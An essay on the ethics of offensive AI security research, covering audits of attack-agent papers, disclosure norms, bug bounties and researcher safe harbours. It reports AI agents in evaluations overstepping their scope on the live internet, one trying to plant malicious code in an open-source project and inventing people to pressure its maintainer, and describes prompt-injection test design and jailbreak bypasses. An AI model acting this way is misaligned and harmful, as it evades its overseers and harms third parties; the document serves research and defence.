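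Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) released almost everything from *LLMs as Hackers*, including the agent, the practice machines and the logs, so that others could repeat the work. Their agent tries to turn an ordinary user's account on a Linux computer into an administrator's. With GPT-4-Turbo, it exploited between 33% and 83% of the test flaws, depending on the setup, compared with 75% for professional human testers. Neither team measured whether its choice helped or stopped any attackers, so both choices are defensible, but nobody knows which did less harm.

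### Tests that reached real people

Both of those teams confined their attacks to closed practice systems. The two outside evaluators in OpenAI's August 2026 disclosure failed to do so. Those incidents were separate from the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

The larger incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had asked agents to capture a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the providers' cyber filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and some agents reused accounts that others had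 left behind, so these counts are a poor guide to how often such actions would happen elsewhere.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet. An error in the instructions also led some agents to believe they could not solve the task within its limits, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. The activity began on 25 July. The tests themselves were not monitored as they ran, and AISI's general security monitoring caught the activity on 28 July.

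The other evaluator, the security company Irregular, meant to keep its tests offline. OpenAI said a configuration error connected them to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. The name of an invented target happened to match a real web address. A model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used login details it found there.

These incidents changed what counts as reasonable care. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope. Telling a model to stay within a test is still sensible, but a team has to assume that the model may ignore the instruction.

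### What 54 papers reported

Individual precedents can't show whether such care is common. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, looked for evidence in papers that introduce autonomous attack agents. In June 2026 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and kept 35 of 215 results. To include work available only as preprints, they also checked 186 papers citing the field's two earliest studies and kept 19. Every agent in the final 54 papers carried out attacks in a reported experiment. The audit excludes simple ability tests, chatbots that only give advice and programs that only write exploits, so its percentages do not describe all research on attacks or misuse.

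Happe and Cito drew up eleven dimensions, all based on the Menlo principles and the 2026 rules of six security conferences except for one about future models, which they added themselves.

| Dimension | What the 54 papers reported |
|---|---|
| Ethics section | 20 had one, 17 discussed ethics elsewhere, 17 did not discuss it |
| Stakeholders and benefits | 30 named at least two groups, 24 named one |
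| Harms weighed against benefits | 4 weighed them explicitly, 20 mentioned both, 30 did neither |
| Dual use | 19 gave a concrete example, 12 only mentioned it, 23 did not |
| Effect of future models | 2 considered added harm, 7 only improvements, 45 neither |
| Protection of the experiment | 18 described several measures, 31 one, 5 none |
| Ethics review | 1 mentioned a screening, 9 mentioned none where it might have applied, 44 did not need it |
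| Reporting of new software flaws | 1 found and reported flaws, 53 found none |
| Reporting of bypassed safeguards | 9 bypassed safeguards without reporting that they told the provider, 3 chose a model with weaker safeguards, 42 did neither |
| Conditions of release | 21 released code, 6 printed attack prompts, 4 restricted release for security reasons, 23 released neither and gave no security reason |
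| Advice for defenders | 4 gave advice specific to AI attackers, 13 general advice, 37 none |

Thirty-one papers (57%) recognised dual use, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete mitigation. A mitigation counted if the paper reported a flaw or bypass to the company responsible, restricted release for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Forty-nine papers (91%) described measures to protect the experiment, such as isolated machines or a human who approved each command, but these don't protect other people once someone has downloaded the agent and removed them.

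The size of the gap depends heavily on how mitigation is defined. If general security advice counts, about a third of the papers offered some. Happe and Cito also calculated the most charitable estimate, assuming that every team that kept its code and prompts private did so to prevent misuse, and that every team that protected its laboratory had recognised dual use. On those assumptions, 52 papers recognised the risk and 38 did something about it. This estimate is surely too generous, since teams also keep code private for commercial reasons or because it is untidy, but the four-to-one ratio leaves out any team that was careful and did not explain itself.

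In nine papers (17%), researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the provider. This practice goes back to the field's two earliest papers, one of which Happe and Cito wrote themselves. They think researchers have come to see a bypass as an ordinary step in getting an agent to work. Without a report, a provider may never learn that its safeguard fails. In three other papers, including Fang and colleagues', researchers did tell providers about dangerous abilities they had seen.

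Happe and Cito stress that they are judging what the papers report, not how the researchers behaved. A team may have emailed the provider without mentioning it, especially when space was short, and a paper can describe a precaution that did not work. Happe did the main coding, two language models repeated it, and he and Cito reviewed the disagreements. Five of the papers were their own or their collaborators', which gave them inside knowledge but also a stake in the result. Most of the papers were written before the conferences' current rules, so they show what authors volunteered when few conferences required disclosure.

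### The conferences' rules for 2026

Conferences can change this because computer scientists depend on them to publish. This table follows Happe and Cito's comparison. "Sometimes" means that a conference requires the item only in certain cases, or encourages it without requiring it.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Weighing harms and benefits | Mitigations | Ethics review and flaw reporting |
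|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Sometimes |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| ACM CCS | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| NDSS | Sometimes | Required | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule | No rule |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

All six can reject a paper on ethical grounds, including AsiaCCS, whose guidance is only a sentence or two. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, list USENIX as the only one of the four largest conferences with a mandatory section. The calls for papers they studied end in 2025, which may explain the difference over IEEE S&P. The rules change from year to year, so authors should check the current call.

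USENIX's rules are the most detailed. Authors must identify everyone the work could affect, list the harms they reduced and those they did not, and give separate justifications for running the study and for publishing it. For tests on live services, including model APIs, they must consider the provider's costs and the effects on other customers, and look for ways to make the experiment smaller. They must also consider their own team, and junior members must be free to decide what is right for them. USENIX considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then advise others on how to avoid it.

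Authors must also share their code and data when they submit a paper, or explain why they can't. One reason USENIX accepts for withholding them is that attackers could use the method before defences are in place.

Several conferences also have research ethics committees, which advise on difficult papers and leave the decision to the programme chairs. IEEE S&P and USENIX set up theirs in 2022, after University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately flawed code to the developers of Linux without their consent. Many of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed saw the dispute that followed as a turning point.

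It is too early to know whether the rules reduce harm. In the first round after USENIX made the ethics section mandatory for 2025, it rejected over 20% of submissions, mainly because the section was missing. This shows that the conference can get authors to write about ethics. Some of the 20 researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed worried that authors would have language models write the section. Happe and Cito expect that authors could satisfy most of the rules by describing harms without preventing any. Even USENIX lets authors list a harm as unmitigated, although its reviewers can then ask why the study went ahead.

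### Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

The case for withholding attack tools has become stronger as agents have improved. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, point out that traditional tools had narrow functions and trained operators, whereas agents greatly reduce the skill needed to attack. Attacking is also cheaper than defending. Fang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that their agent cost $8.80 per successful exploit, against $25 for a human expert. A team cannot take back an agent it has released, and even a weak agent can become more dangerous without further work by the team, because users can connect it to a newer model. Only two of the 54 audited papers considered this possibility.

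Withholding research can also do harm, because attackers do their own and do not publish it. If honest researchers keep quiet, defenders may prepare for the wrong threat, customers cannot compare products, and nobody can check a provider's reassurances. Fang and colleagues showed system owners that they should repair flaws sooner, because a cheap program could now exploit a flaw using only its published description. The owners could act on this without seeing the prompt the researchers used.

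Many disputes about publication become easier to resolve once a team separates the finding from the tool. Shevlane's objection to partial publication applies to people who need to use a model, but people who need a warning can often do without the tool. Disputes remain difficult when defenders need the attack itself, for example to test a fix or train a filter.

In those cases, the decision depends on how fast defenders can make repairs and how soon attackers would find the method anyway. Suppose owners repair 10% of the remaining vulnerable machines each week. After eight weeks, 43% would still be vulnerable, so delaying the tool that long would spare more than half of the machines. But if criminals have a 5% chance each week of discovering the attack themselves, there is a 34% chance they will do so within that time. If owners would not start repairs without a public warning, keeping everything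 secret would leave every machine vulnerable and still carry that 34% risk. With these numbers, the team should publish the warning immediately and delay the tool.

A short delay before publication is often appropriate for hosted models because the provider can change a filter for all its customers at once, whereas old software on thousands of separate machines takes much longer to repair. A team should also consider what its tool adds to those already available. Withholding the tool protects almost nobody if a free program does the same thing, but a method that works where all the known ones fail calls for much more caution.

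### A worked decision

Suppose a team wants to know how often a hosted model obeys instructions hidden in an email it is only supposed to summarise. A criminal could use this weakness to make someone's AI assistant forward private messages. The provider has agreed to the test in writing.

The team invents 200 emails and makes two versions of each, for a total of 400 requests. One version contains a hidden instruction to end the summary with the word "marigold". The other leaves it out, to show how often the word appears by chance. If 30 of the 200 altered emails produce the word and none of the plain ones do, the estimated rate is 15%, give or take about five percentage points. Using 20,000 emails would reduce the margin to about half a point, but the extra precision would hardly change anyone's decision, and the larger test would use more of the provider's computing power and probably trigger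 its alarms.

A model that adds the harmless word "marigold" might still refuse to forward a password, so the team cannot report 15% as the rate of successful theft. If the first stage shows an effect, a second stage could ask the model to send an invented password to an invented address. Otherwise, the team has no need to go further with these emails.

**Containment.** The mailbox is a program on the team's own computer, and its "send" command only writes to a log. A firewall blocks every connection except the one to the provider's API. The team also turns off the provider's web search tool, which would run on the provider's servers, outside the team's firewall. All the invented addresses end in ".example", which nobody can register, so a made-up company cannot turn out to be real, as Irregular's did. Someone watches the log and stops the test if the program tries to connect to anything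 other than the API.

With this design, the study uses no stranger's data, attacks nobody else's system and puts a negligible load on the service. An ethics board would probably conclude that it involves no human subjects. The team should still write down its reasoning and ask a security researcher outside the project to look for risks the team missed. The test is worth running because the remaining risk is small and people who let AI assistants read their email would benefit from the answer.

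The team can publish the success rates, the model version and dates, the mailbox program, the scoring code and the plain emails. It should also publish the hidden requests if they resemble ones already in published papers, since they would add little for an attacker and would let others repeat the test. If one unusual wording works 90% of the time, the team should publish the rate, describe the wording only in general terms and give the provider time to respond. Before releasing the wording itself, the team would need to consider whether it also works on other companies' models, because the provider's fix would not protect those companies' users.

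## Reporting flaws and the case for a safe harbour

Computer security researchers have long given companies time to respond before publishing a flaw. A researcher who finds a flaw in a photo app, for example, tells its maker privately, and the two agree on a publication date, which Longpre and colleagues say is usually 90 days after the report. The maker writes a fix, customers install it, and the researcher publishes the details. The flaw usually also gets a number in a public catalogue, so customers can check whether their version has it. The private period keeps criminals from reading about the flaw before anyone can repair it, and the deadline stops the maker from keeping it secret indefinitely.

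AI companies work this way when they find flaws in other people's software. OpenAI prefers to email the vendor's security team or use a private reporting channel, and avoids public bug trackers by default. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of the vulnerabilities, or about 12%, had been patched (Anthropic, 2026). That share should rise as maintainers work through the reports, but the backlog shows that flaws can be found much faster than they are fixed, even when everyone agrees what a fix would look like.

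### Why models fit the process badly

With a hosted model, people often disagree about what would count as a fix. OpenAI wrote in the 2024 rules of its security bounty that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. Suppose a disguised request gets past a model's safeguards 40% of the time when a team reports it, and 6% of the time after the provider updates its filter. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts still has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, whereas a properly patched photo app would resist all 50.

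A deadline is less useful when nobody can tell whether the repair is finished. The team and the provider can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand how to measure the repair. For example, the team could report half of its test prompts and use the rest to check that the provider's filter blocks more than the reported wording. If they agree that a flaw is repaired when attacks succeed less than 1% of the time, the team needs about 300 trials without a successful attack to show this with 95% confidence.

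The same weakness may also affect several companies. A team whose prompt works on four providers' models must negotiate four publication dates, and a provider that announces its fix early could reveal the method to people who will use it on the other three. The simplest arrangement is one date for all four, with an earlier date if attackers start using the method.

A provider's confidentiality rules can make it harder to report a flaw to other affected companies. Until May 2026, Anthropic (2026) asked researchers to send separate reports to every affected AI company. Its current bounty policy, published that month, forbids them to tell any third party about a flaw without its written permission. In the same policy, Anthropic promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other organisations' services. A cautious team would therefore tell a second provider what it found in that provider's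 own model and leave Claude out of the report. If an open-weight model has the same flaw, its developer cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded, so delaying disclosure protects their users much less.

Some findings show a model working as trained rather than a bug. A model can write persuasive propaganda because its developer trained it to write well, and the provider may have nothing specific to repair. Holding back such a result for 90 days would achieve little. Researchers could send the provider a draft a week or two before publication to catch factual errors, and keep the longer delay for a prompt that reliably defeats a safeguard.

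Customers also lack the public record of flaws that they have for ordinary software. OpenAI's policy on assigning vulnerability numbers excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour. A hospital that builds a booking assistant on a hosted OpenAI model can look up known flaws in its database software, but OpenAI will not issue a numbered entry for a jailbreak that affects the assistant.

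Researchers have no agreed practice for disclosing flaws. Longpre and colleagues found that people they knew in the field disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts. Some shared their most sensitive findings only with close contacts, which kept them from most defenders as well as attackers.

### What the bug bounties pay for

Bug bounties give researchers somewhere to report flaws and sometimes pay them, but the public programmes of the three largest American providers mostly exclude attacks on the model's behaviour.

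| Programme | What it covers | Jailbreaks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Conventional flaws in OpenAI's systems | Excluded | Up to $20,000 in 2024, raised to $100,000 in 2025 |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Excluded | Up to $7,500 |
| OpenAI bio bounty | Attacks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Included, for accepted applicants | Up to $50,000 |
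| Anthropic bug bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Excluded, but Anthropic takes reports by email | Varies; $100 where a third party makes the fix |
| Google AI bounty | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | Excluded, but Google encourages reports | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |

The maximum rewards are a poor guide to what most people earn. In spring 2026, DIGIT reported that rewards in OpenAI's security bounty had averaged $590.95 over the previous three months. The safety bounty had paid an average of $500 for two reports in its first few days. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, that programme's maximum reward is $7,500, for severe problems that a researcher can reproduce consistently and knows how to reduce.

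Google launched its AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company does not think a bug bounty is the right way to handle jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues (cases where a model pursues something its developer did not intend). The highest basic reward is for what Google calls "rogue actions". Bonuses can raise a payment to $30,000, according to company rules quoted by VPNHub.

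OpenAI's safety bounty covers some of what Google leaves out. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of hidden text that hijacks a victim's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. The hidden instruction in the previous section's invented email study would not qualify, because it succeeded in only 15% of cases. A criminal who sent 10,000 such emails would still succeed about 1,500 times. A threshold spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but 50% is too high for attacks that take almost no effort to repeat.

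#### Paying for jailbreaks in private

OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks. In July 2026, it turned a temporary contest on biological risks into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The reward is for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats an entire challenge OpenAI has set in advance. DIGIT reports that Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in 2025.

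These contests weaken the argument that jailbreaks cannot fit into a bounty programme. They fit when the provider defines success beforehand, as OpenAI does with its biosafety challenge. Success would be harder to define for a question such as whether a model gives worse security advice in Swahili than in English, and a reward scheme may be the wrong tool for that.

The private programme can also keep findings out of the scientific literature. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. A doctoral student could earn more from one success than from a year's stipend but be unable to include the work in a thesis. OpenAI learns about the weakness, but its customers and competitors may not.

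#### Confidentiality and promises not to sue

Both OpenAI and Anthropic keep more control over publication than a software maker has under an ordinary disclosure deadline. OpenAI's 2024 rules required researchers to keep a flaw confidential until its security team released them from that requirement, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Missing that target did not free the researcher to publish. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose their findings and asks only to coordinate the timing. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, but its policy sets no deadline for agreeing on when to publish. The European code of practice gives its chosen evaluators better terms, normally limiting the delay to 30 business days.

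The promises not to sue differ more. OpenAI extended its promise to research on model behaviour, even though it paid no ordinary bounty for the results. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith work that follows its bounty policy, but that policy places jailbreaks out of scope. Anthropic also provides an email address for reporting jailbreaks of Claude, yet its usage policy forbids deliberate jailbreaking and its legal promise does not clearly cover it. The company could remove this contradiction with one sentence. The 2024 audit of company terms found no promise from Google not to sue.

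OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules take precedence over any other agreement that conflicts with them, but its current service terms also prevail over conflicting documents, and its usage policy now bans "unsolicited safety testing". Before starting, a researcher who relies on the bounty promise should ask OpenAI which document takes precedence.

### An attack that OpenAI approved

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered information that OpenAI had meant to keep secret, and did so without a dispute. Using only the public API, they extracted the complete final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found one of the internal dimensions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used model, and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost under $2,000.

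The team got OpenAI's approval before it extracted any parameters. It then worked with the company to confirm the results, deleted the data it had taken, and left the GPT-3.5 Turbo figure out of the paper at OpenAI's request. It also told every other provider it knew to be vulnerable about the attack. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder before the paper came out in March 2024.

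This was close to an ordinary software disclosure because the providers could fix the flaw by changing what the API returned, without retraining a model. Such fixes may also remove information that other researchers used for harmless measurements.

The approval also mattered legally. Extracting part of a model is hard to distinguish from the reverse engineering that OpenAI's terms prohibit, so without permission the test would likely have breached the contract. But the team was unusually well connected, with many members working at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's employees improves the chance of a favourable answer, and that people without such contacts may hear nothing. The case shows that a provider can agree to an intrusive test of its model, but it is weak evidence that a student who wrote to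 the same company would get a reply.

### The Cathedral dispute

Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, tested Anthropic's internal business systems rather than Claude. Its AI agents got in through other companies' commercial software, Abdullahi (2026) reported that October in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Cathedral says the agents reached pay and job offers, meeting transcripts, and messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*.

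Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. These held some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Washington Post, Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the "under 12 hours" figure covers only the successful part of the test.

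The companies agree that Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme for outside researchers, but disagree about whether it followed the rules. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not follow them fully, did not disclose everything it had done and exaggerated the national security implications. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice. Anthropic benefits if the finding seems modest, and Cathedral benefits if it seems dramatic, because it sells AI security tools to companies and government.

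The argument is probably about the limits set by Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026. Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, and they must avoid reading exposed data and keep no copies. Opening one harmless record would normally prove that an agent had got into a payroll system. Cathedral could answer that each system needed its own proof, and without a full log of the agents' actions, nobody outside can say how much the agents read. The policy also bars researchers from telling third parties about a flaw unless Anthropic first agrees in writing. The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, but neither side has published the correspondence that would show whether Anthropic had agreed.

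Another difficulty is that the vulnerable software belonged to other companies. Anthropic's previous disclosure policy expressly excluded systems run by third parties, even those under an Anthropic web address. The May policy does not contain that exclusion, and it offers $100 at Anthropic's discretion for flaws that a third party fixes. But Anthropic can only give permission for what it controls, so if Cathedral's agents entered a supplier's servers, they needed the supplier's consent too.

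Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, although every large company struggles with this. Whether the finding is true and whether the researchers broke the rules are separate questions. A clearer agreement would have helped both sides. It could have named the permitted systems and suppliers, limited the number of records an agent might open, and required a complete log. Carlini's 2024 team and OpenAI had agreed on the most intrusive step before anyone took it.

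### What Longpre and colleagues propose

Few researchers can negotiate a separate agreement for every study. Longpre and colleagues therefore want providers to make two standing promises to anyone who does good-faith research. The promises would cover any flaw in an AI system, including output that the usage policy forbids. A researcher could then ask a model for 500 phishing emails to measure how often it writes them, as long as no real person received the emails and the researcher promptly reported the results to the provider.

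Under the legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to threaten or sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorised under computer crime law, not claim that they had broken a technical lock on copyrighted material, and waive the parts of its terms that prohibit the research. If someone else sued them, the company would make it known that they had acted in good faith. Researchers have had reason to fear legal action. In its December 2023 terms, Midjourney warned that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". At the time, researchers were investigating whether its image generator copied protected work.

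The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts, because a promise not to sue does little for a researcher who has lost access. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would not restrict a study merely because the results might hurt its business. It would offer an access programme with independent and timely review, explain and reconsider suspensions, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

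In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the company has put in scope;
- report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would be illegal;
- avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or invading anyone's privacy;
- stop as soon as they come across someone else's data, report it and delete every copy.

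#### Who decides what counts as good faith

The most important condition of the legal safe harbour, according to Longpre and colleagues, is that the company must not have sole discretion to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Researchers would have little protection if the company could withdraw it from anyone who embarrassed it. They would instead have to justify their conduct against the published rules, in court if necessary. An independent reviewer would ideally hear appeals against account suspensions, because a lawsuit would take far too long.

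Anthropic's current policy still reserves "final and sole discretion", although the company generally presumes good faith in people who follow its guidelines. HackerOne advises the two sides in a dispute to look to common practice in security research. That standard is fairer, but somebody still has to apply it. In the Cathedral case, for example, both companies appealed to rules or good practice and reached opposite conclusions.

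#### How universities could approve accounts

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the provider let trusted universities, government bodies and nonprofits approve researchers, so that the decision is not entirely the provider's. The provider would give each organisation its own API keys. The organisation would decide which of its people could use them and would answer for any misuse. If someone used a stolen key from one university to request malware, the provider could trace the key and suspend it without closing other researchers' accounts.

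They propose to start with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that already passes computing credits from AI companies to researchers. As a precedent, the University of Michigan has acted as the intermediary for independent researchers using Meta's user data. Access to a dataset is easier to supervise than access to a model that can write exploits, so this precedent is better evidence that the arrangement can be administered than that it would be safe.

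A provider unwilling to share the decision could use registration and appeals instead. Researchers would file a form before starting, with their names, affiliations, API key, timetable and the forbidden subjects they planned to test. When a filter flagged an account, the provider would look for a form covering that account. If it found none, it could suspend the account as usual. Otherwise it would check that the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, that the flagged requests matched the plan, and that nobody had published a flaw without reporting it first. A researcher who was still suspended could appeal and get an answer within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

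Both versions favour people with institutions behind them. Reid Southen, the artist whose repeated bans by Midjourney are the paper's main example, is also one of its authors and the only one listed without an affiliation. He might not have qualified for an exemption under the registration scheme. Making universities responsible for misuse could also make them wary of controversial studies, because their lawyers would carry the risk while the public got most of the benefit. Longpre and colleagues recognise that companies might also choose only a few partners and leave out their critics. Including organisations of independent researchers, such as EleutherAI, would help with some of these problems.

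### Objections to a safe harbour

#### Attackers would pose as researchers

Longpre and colleagues argue that the protection depends on conduct, which the company can examine afterwards, so a criminal could not qualify just by claiming to be doing research. Someone who sold the phishing emails or never reported the flaw would lose the protection, and existing laws would still apply.

This answer works well for lawsuits, because a company normally sues after the event anyway. It works less well for accounts because, as with Cohere's reporting rule, the damage may come before the review. Advance registration deals with most of this problem, since an impostor would need a real institution to vouch for a plan that matched the requests. The provider could also keep blocking individual dangerous answers while leaving the account open. An impostor would gain much less from a safe harbour than from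 a false application to a vetted access programme, because those programmes provide a model with fewer safeguards and a safe harbour does not have to.

#### A company's promise does not bind anyone else

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company can only give up its own civil claims. Prosecutors can still bring charges, and some content is illegal to generate even with the company's permission. They want governments to add their own protections, preferably in statute. A few countries have begun to, and the Justice Department's charging policy provides some of this protection in the United States.

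The company's promise gives researchers more protection from prosecution than this might suggest, because the main American and British computer crime offences depend on whether access was authorised. Once a provider has publicly authorised a kind of testing, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a researcher who stayed within the rules lacked permission. The promise does not protect a researcher who reaches a supplier's server or another customer's conversation, because the provider cannot consent for the supplier and may not be entitled to consent for the customer.

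#### The company could withdraw the promise

Anthropic can change its bounty policy at any time by publishing a new one. Flaws that a researcher disclosed before the change stay under the old policy, which is useful but doesn't protect researchers who have started testing and not yet reported. Someone who began testing on 1 March and reported a flaw on 20 March would fall under the new rules if Anthropic had changed them on 15 March. Tying the protection to the date of the test would fix this with little burden on the company.

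Whole programmes can close as well. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that Google had temporarily stopped accepting reports about product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software. A researcher who had relied on a company's promise could argue in court that the company should honour it, but the case would cost more than most studies. A promise with a fixed term would be more useful, such as one that lasts a year and continues to cover any project registered before it ends. Even without a fixed term, a safe harbour is better than no promise, because withdrawing a public promise attracts more attention than quietly banning a researcher.

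### Who has adopted the proposal

OpenAI has gone furthest of the large providers in offering researchers legal protection. Longpre and colleagues judged its 2024 promise to model safety researchers the closest to a full legal safe harbour. Anthropic still makes a narrower promise and retains its discretion. Neither promise provides a technical safe harbour, because a company can honour a promise not to sue and still close the researcher's account.

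Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) also took the argument to government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress encourages companies to offer bounties and protection for security research but had not done the same for AI safety. They described the companies' terms as an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that any company can adopt to authorise good-faith testing of its AI systems and set out legal protections for testers. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the text builds on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's earlier safe harbour for ordinary security research. It is broader than both because it also covers AI safety and unintended behaviour that may not be a conventional security flaw.

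With a standard text, researchers don't have to interpret a different promise for every company, but the text protects them only if the provider has adopted it. In May 2026, the fields for the AI safe harbour and the older security version were both blank in HackerOne's listing for Anthropic's bounty, although HackerOne had marked Anthropic's previous disclosure programme as covered by the older version. A blank field is not a refusal, and Anthropic makes its own promise in the policy, but using HackerOne's platform does not by itself mean that a company offers HackerOne's protection.

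### Outside audits and uninvited researchers

American lawmakers have recently paid more attention to auditors than to independent researchers. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). On 3 December 2026, the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

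An audit can examine things that API users cannot see, such as internal controls, training records and unreleased models. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and Longpre and colleagues cite research on financial auditing that treats this as a conflict of interest. An auditor also works on the questions set in the contract. Carlini and colleagues (2024) found a leak that the providers had apparently not thought to look for, and an audit checklist written a year earlier would probably have missed it. Audits and outside research therefore complement each other, but a duty to hire an auditor does not oblige a company to give outside researchers accounts or keep those accounts open.

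State transparency laws offer uninvited researchers a little more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Researchers can compare a model's behaviour with these public commitments. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which gives researchers another place to report when a company ignores them. However, the law reserves that term for very serious events, and most jailbreaks would fall far short of it. Its whistleblower protections cover developers' employees, but not an independent researcher who loses an account after reporting a flaw.

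## Judging what the barriers have done to the study of misuse

The case for a safe harbour depends on the claim that the present rules keep people from doing useful research. To test that claim, it helps to look at what people have learned about misuse since 2020, who learned it and what access they had.

### What outsiders learned from GPT-3

Three months after OpenAI opened its API, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, published *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, a study of how extremists might use the API to recruit. They first asked GPT-3 plain questions about extremist groups, and it gave neutral and mostly correct answers. Then they repeated the questions after three question-and-answer pairs in the voice of a believer in QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, and GPT-3 answered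 as a believer would. Given part of a thread from a defunct neo-Nazi forum, it wrote new threads with several speakers. The same research centre had needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training to make GPT-2 imitate the manifestos of mass shooters, and everything the retrained model wrote sounded like a manifesto.

McGuffie and Newhouse got access to the model through OpenAI's academic programme. Both had already written a paper with OpenAI staff about the release of GPT-2. Their evidence consists of samples, each from the first or second attempt at a prompt. This guards against showing only the best results, but it doesn't show how often the model failed. They also did not test the text on readers, so the study shows that the model can imitate extremist writing, but not whether the text would radicalise anyone. They recommended a survey of how believable people find the text, and a test of forums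 filled entirely with generated posts. They called OpenAI's preventive measures strong, but reported no experiment on them.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, did survey readers. It tried GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. According to CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, the model excelled at producing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It also easily copied the style of QAnon, though CSET could not say how potential followers would respond. People chose the most suitable of GPT-3's messages for the survey, which had 1,171 American participants according to IFLScience's *AI writes false news remarkably well with little human input*. The share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five of these messages. The survey measured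 what a person and a model can do together, which is how CSET expected propagandists to work. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reported that the researchers thought no existing system could replace the whole of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 American election.

OpenAI gave CSET free access to GPT-3. CSET called its results a low-end estimate, because a government with more resources and no ethical limits could do more. CSET did not test the messages in a real campaign, which would have meant deceiving strangers on a large scale.

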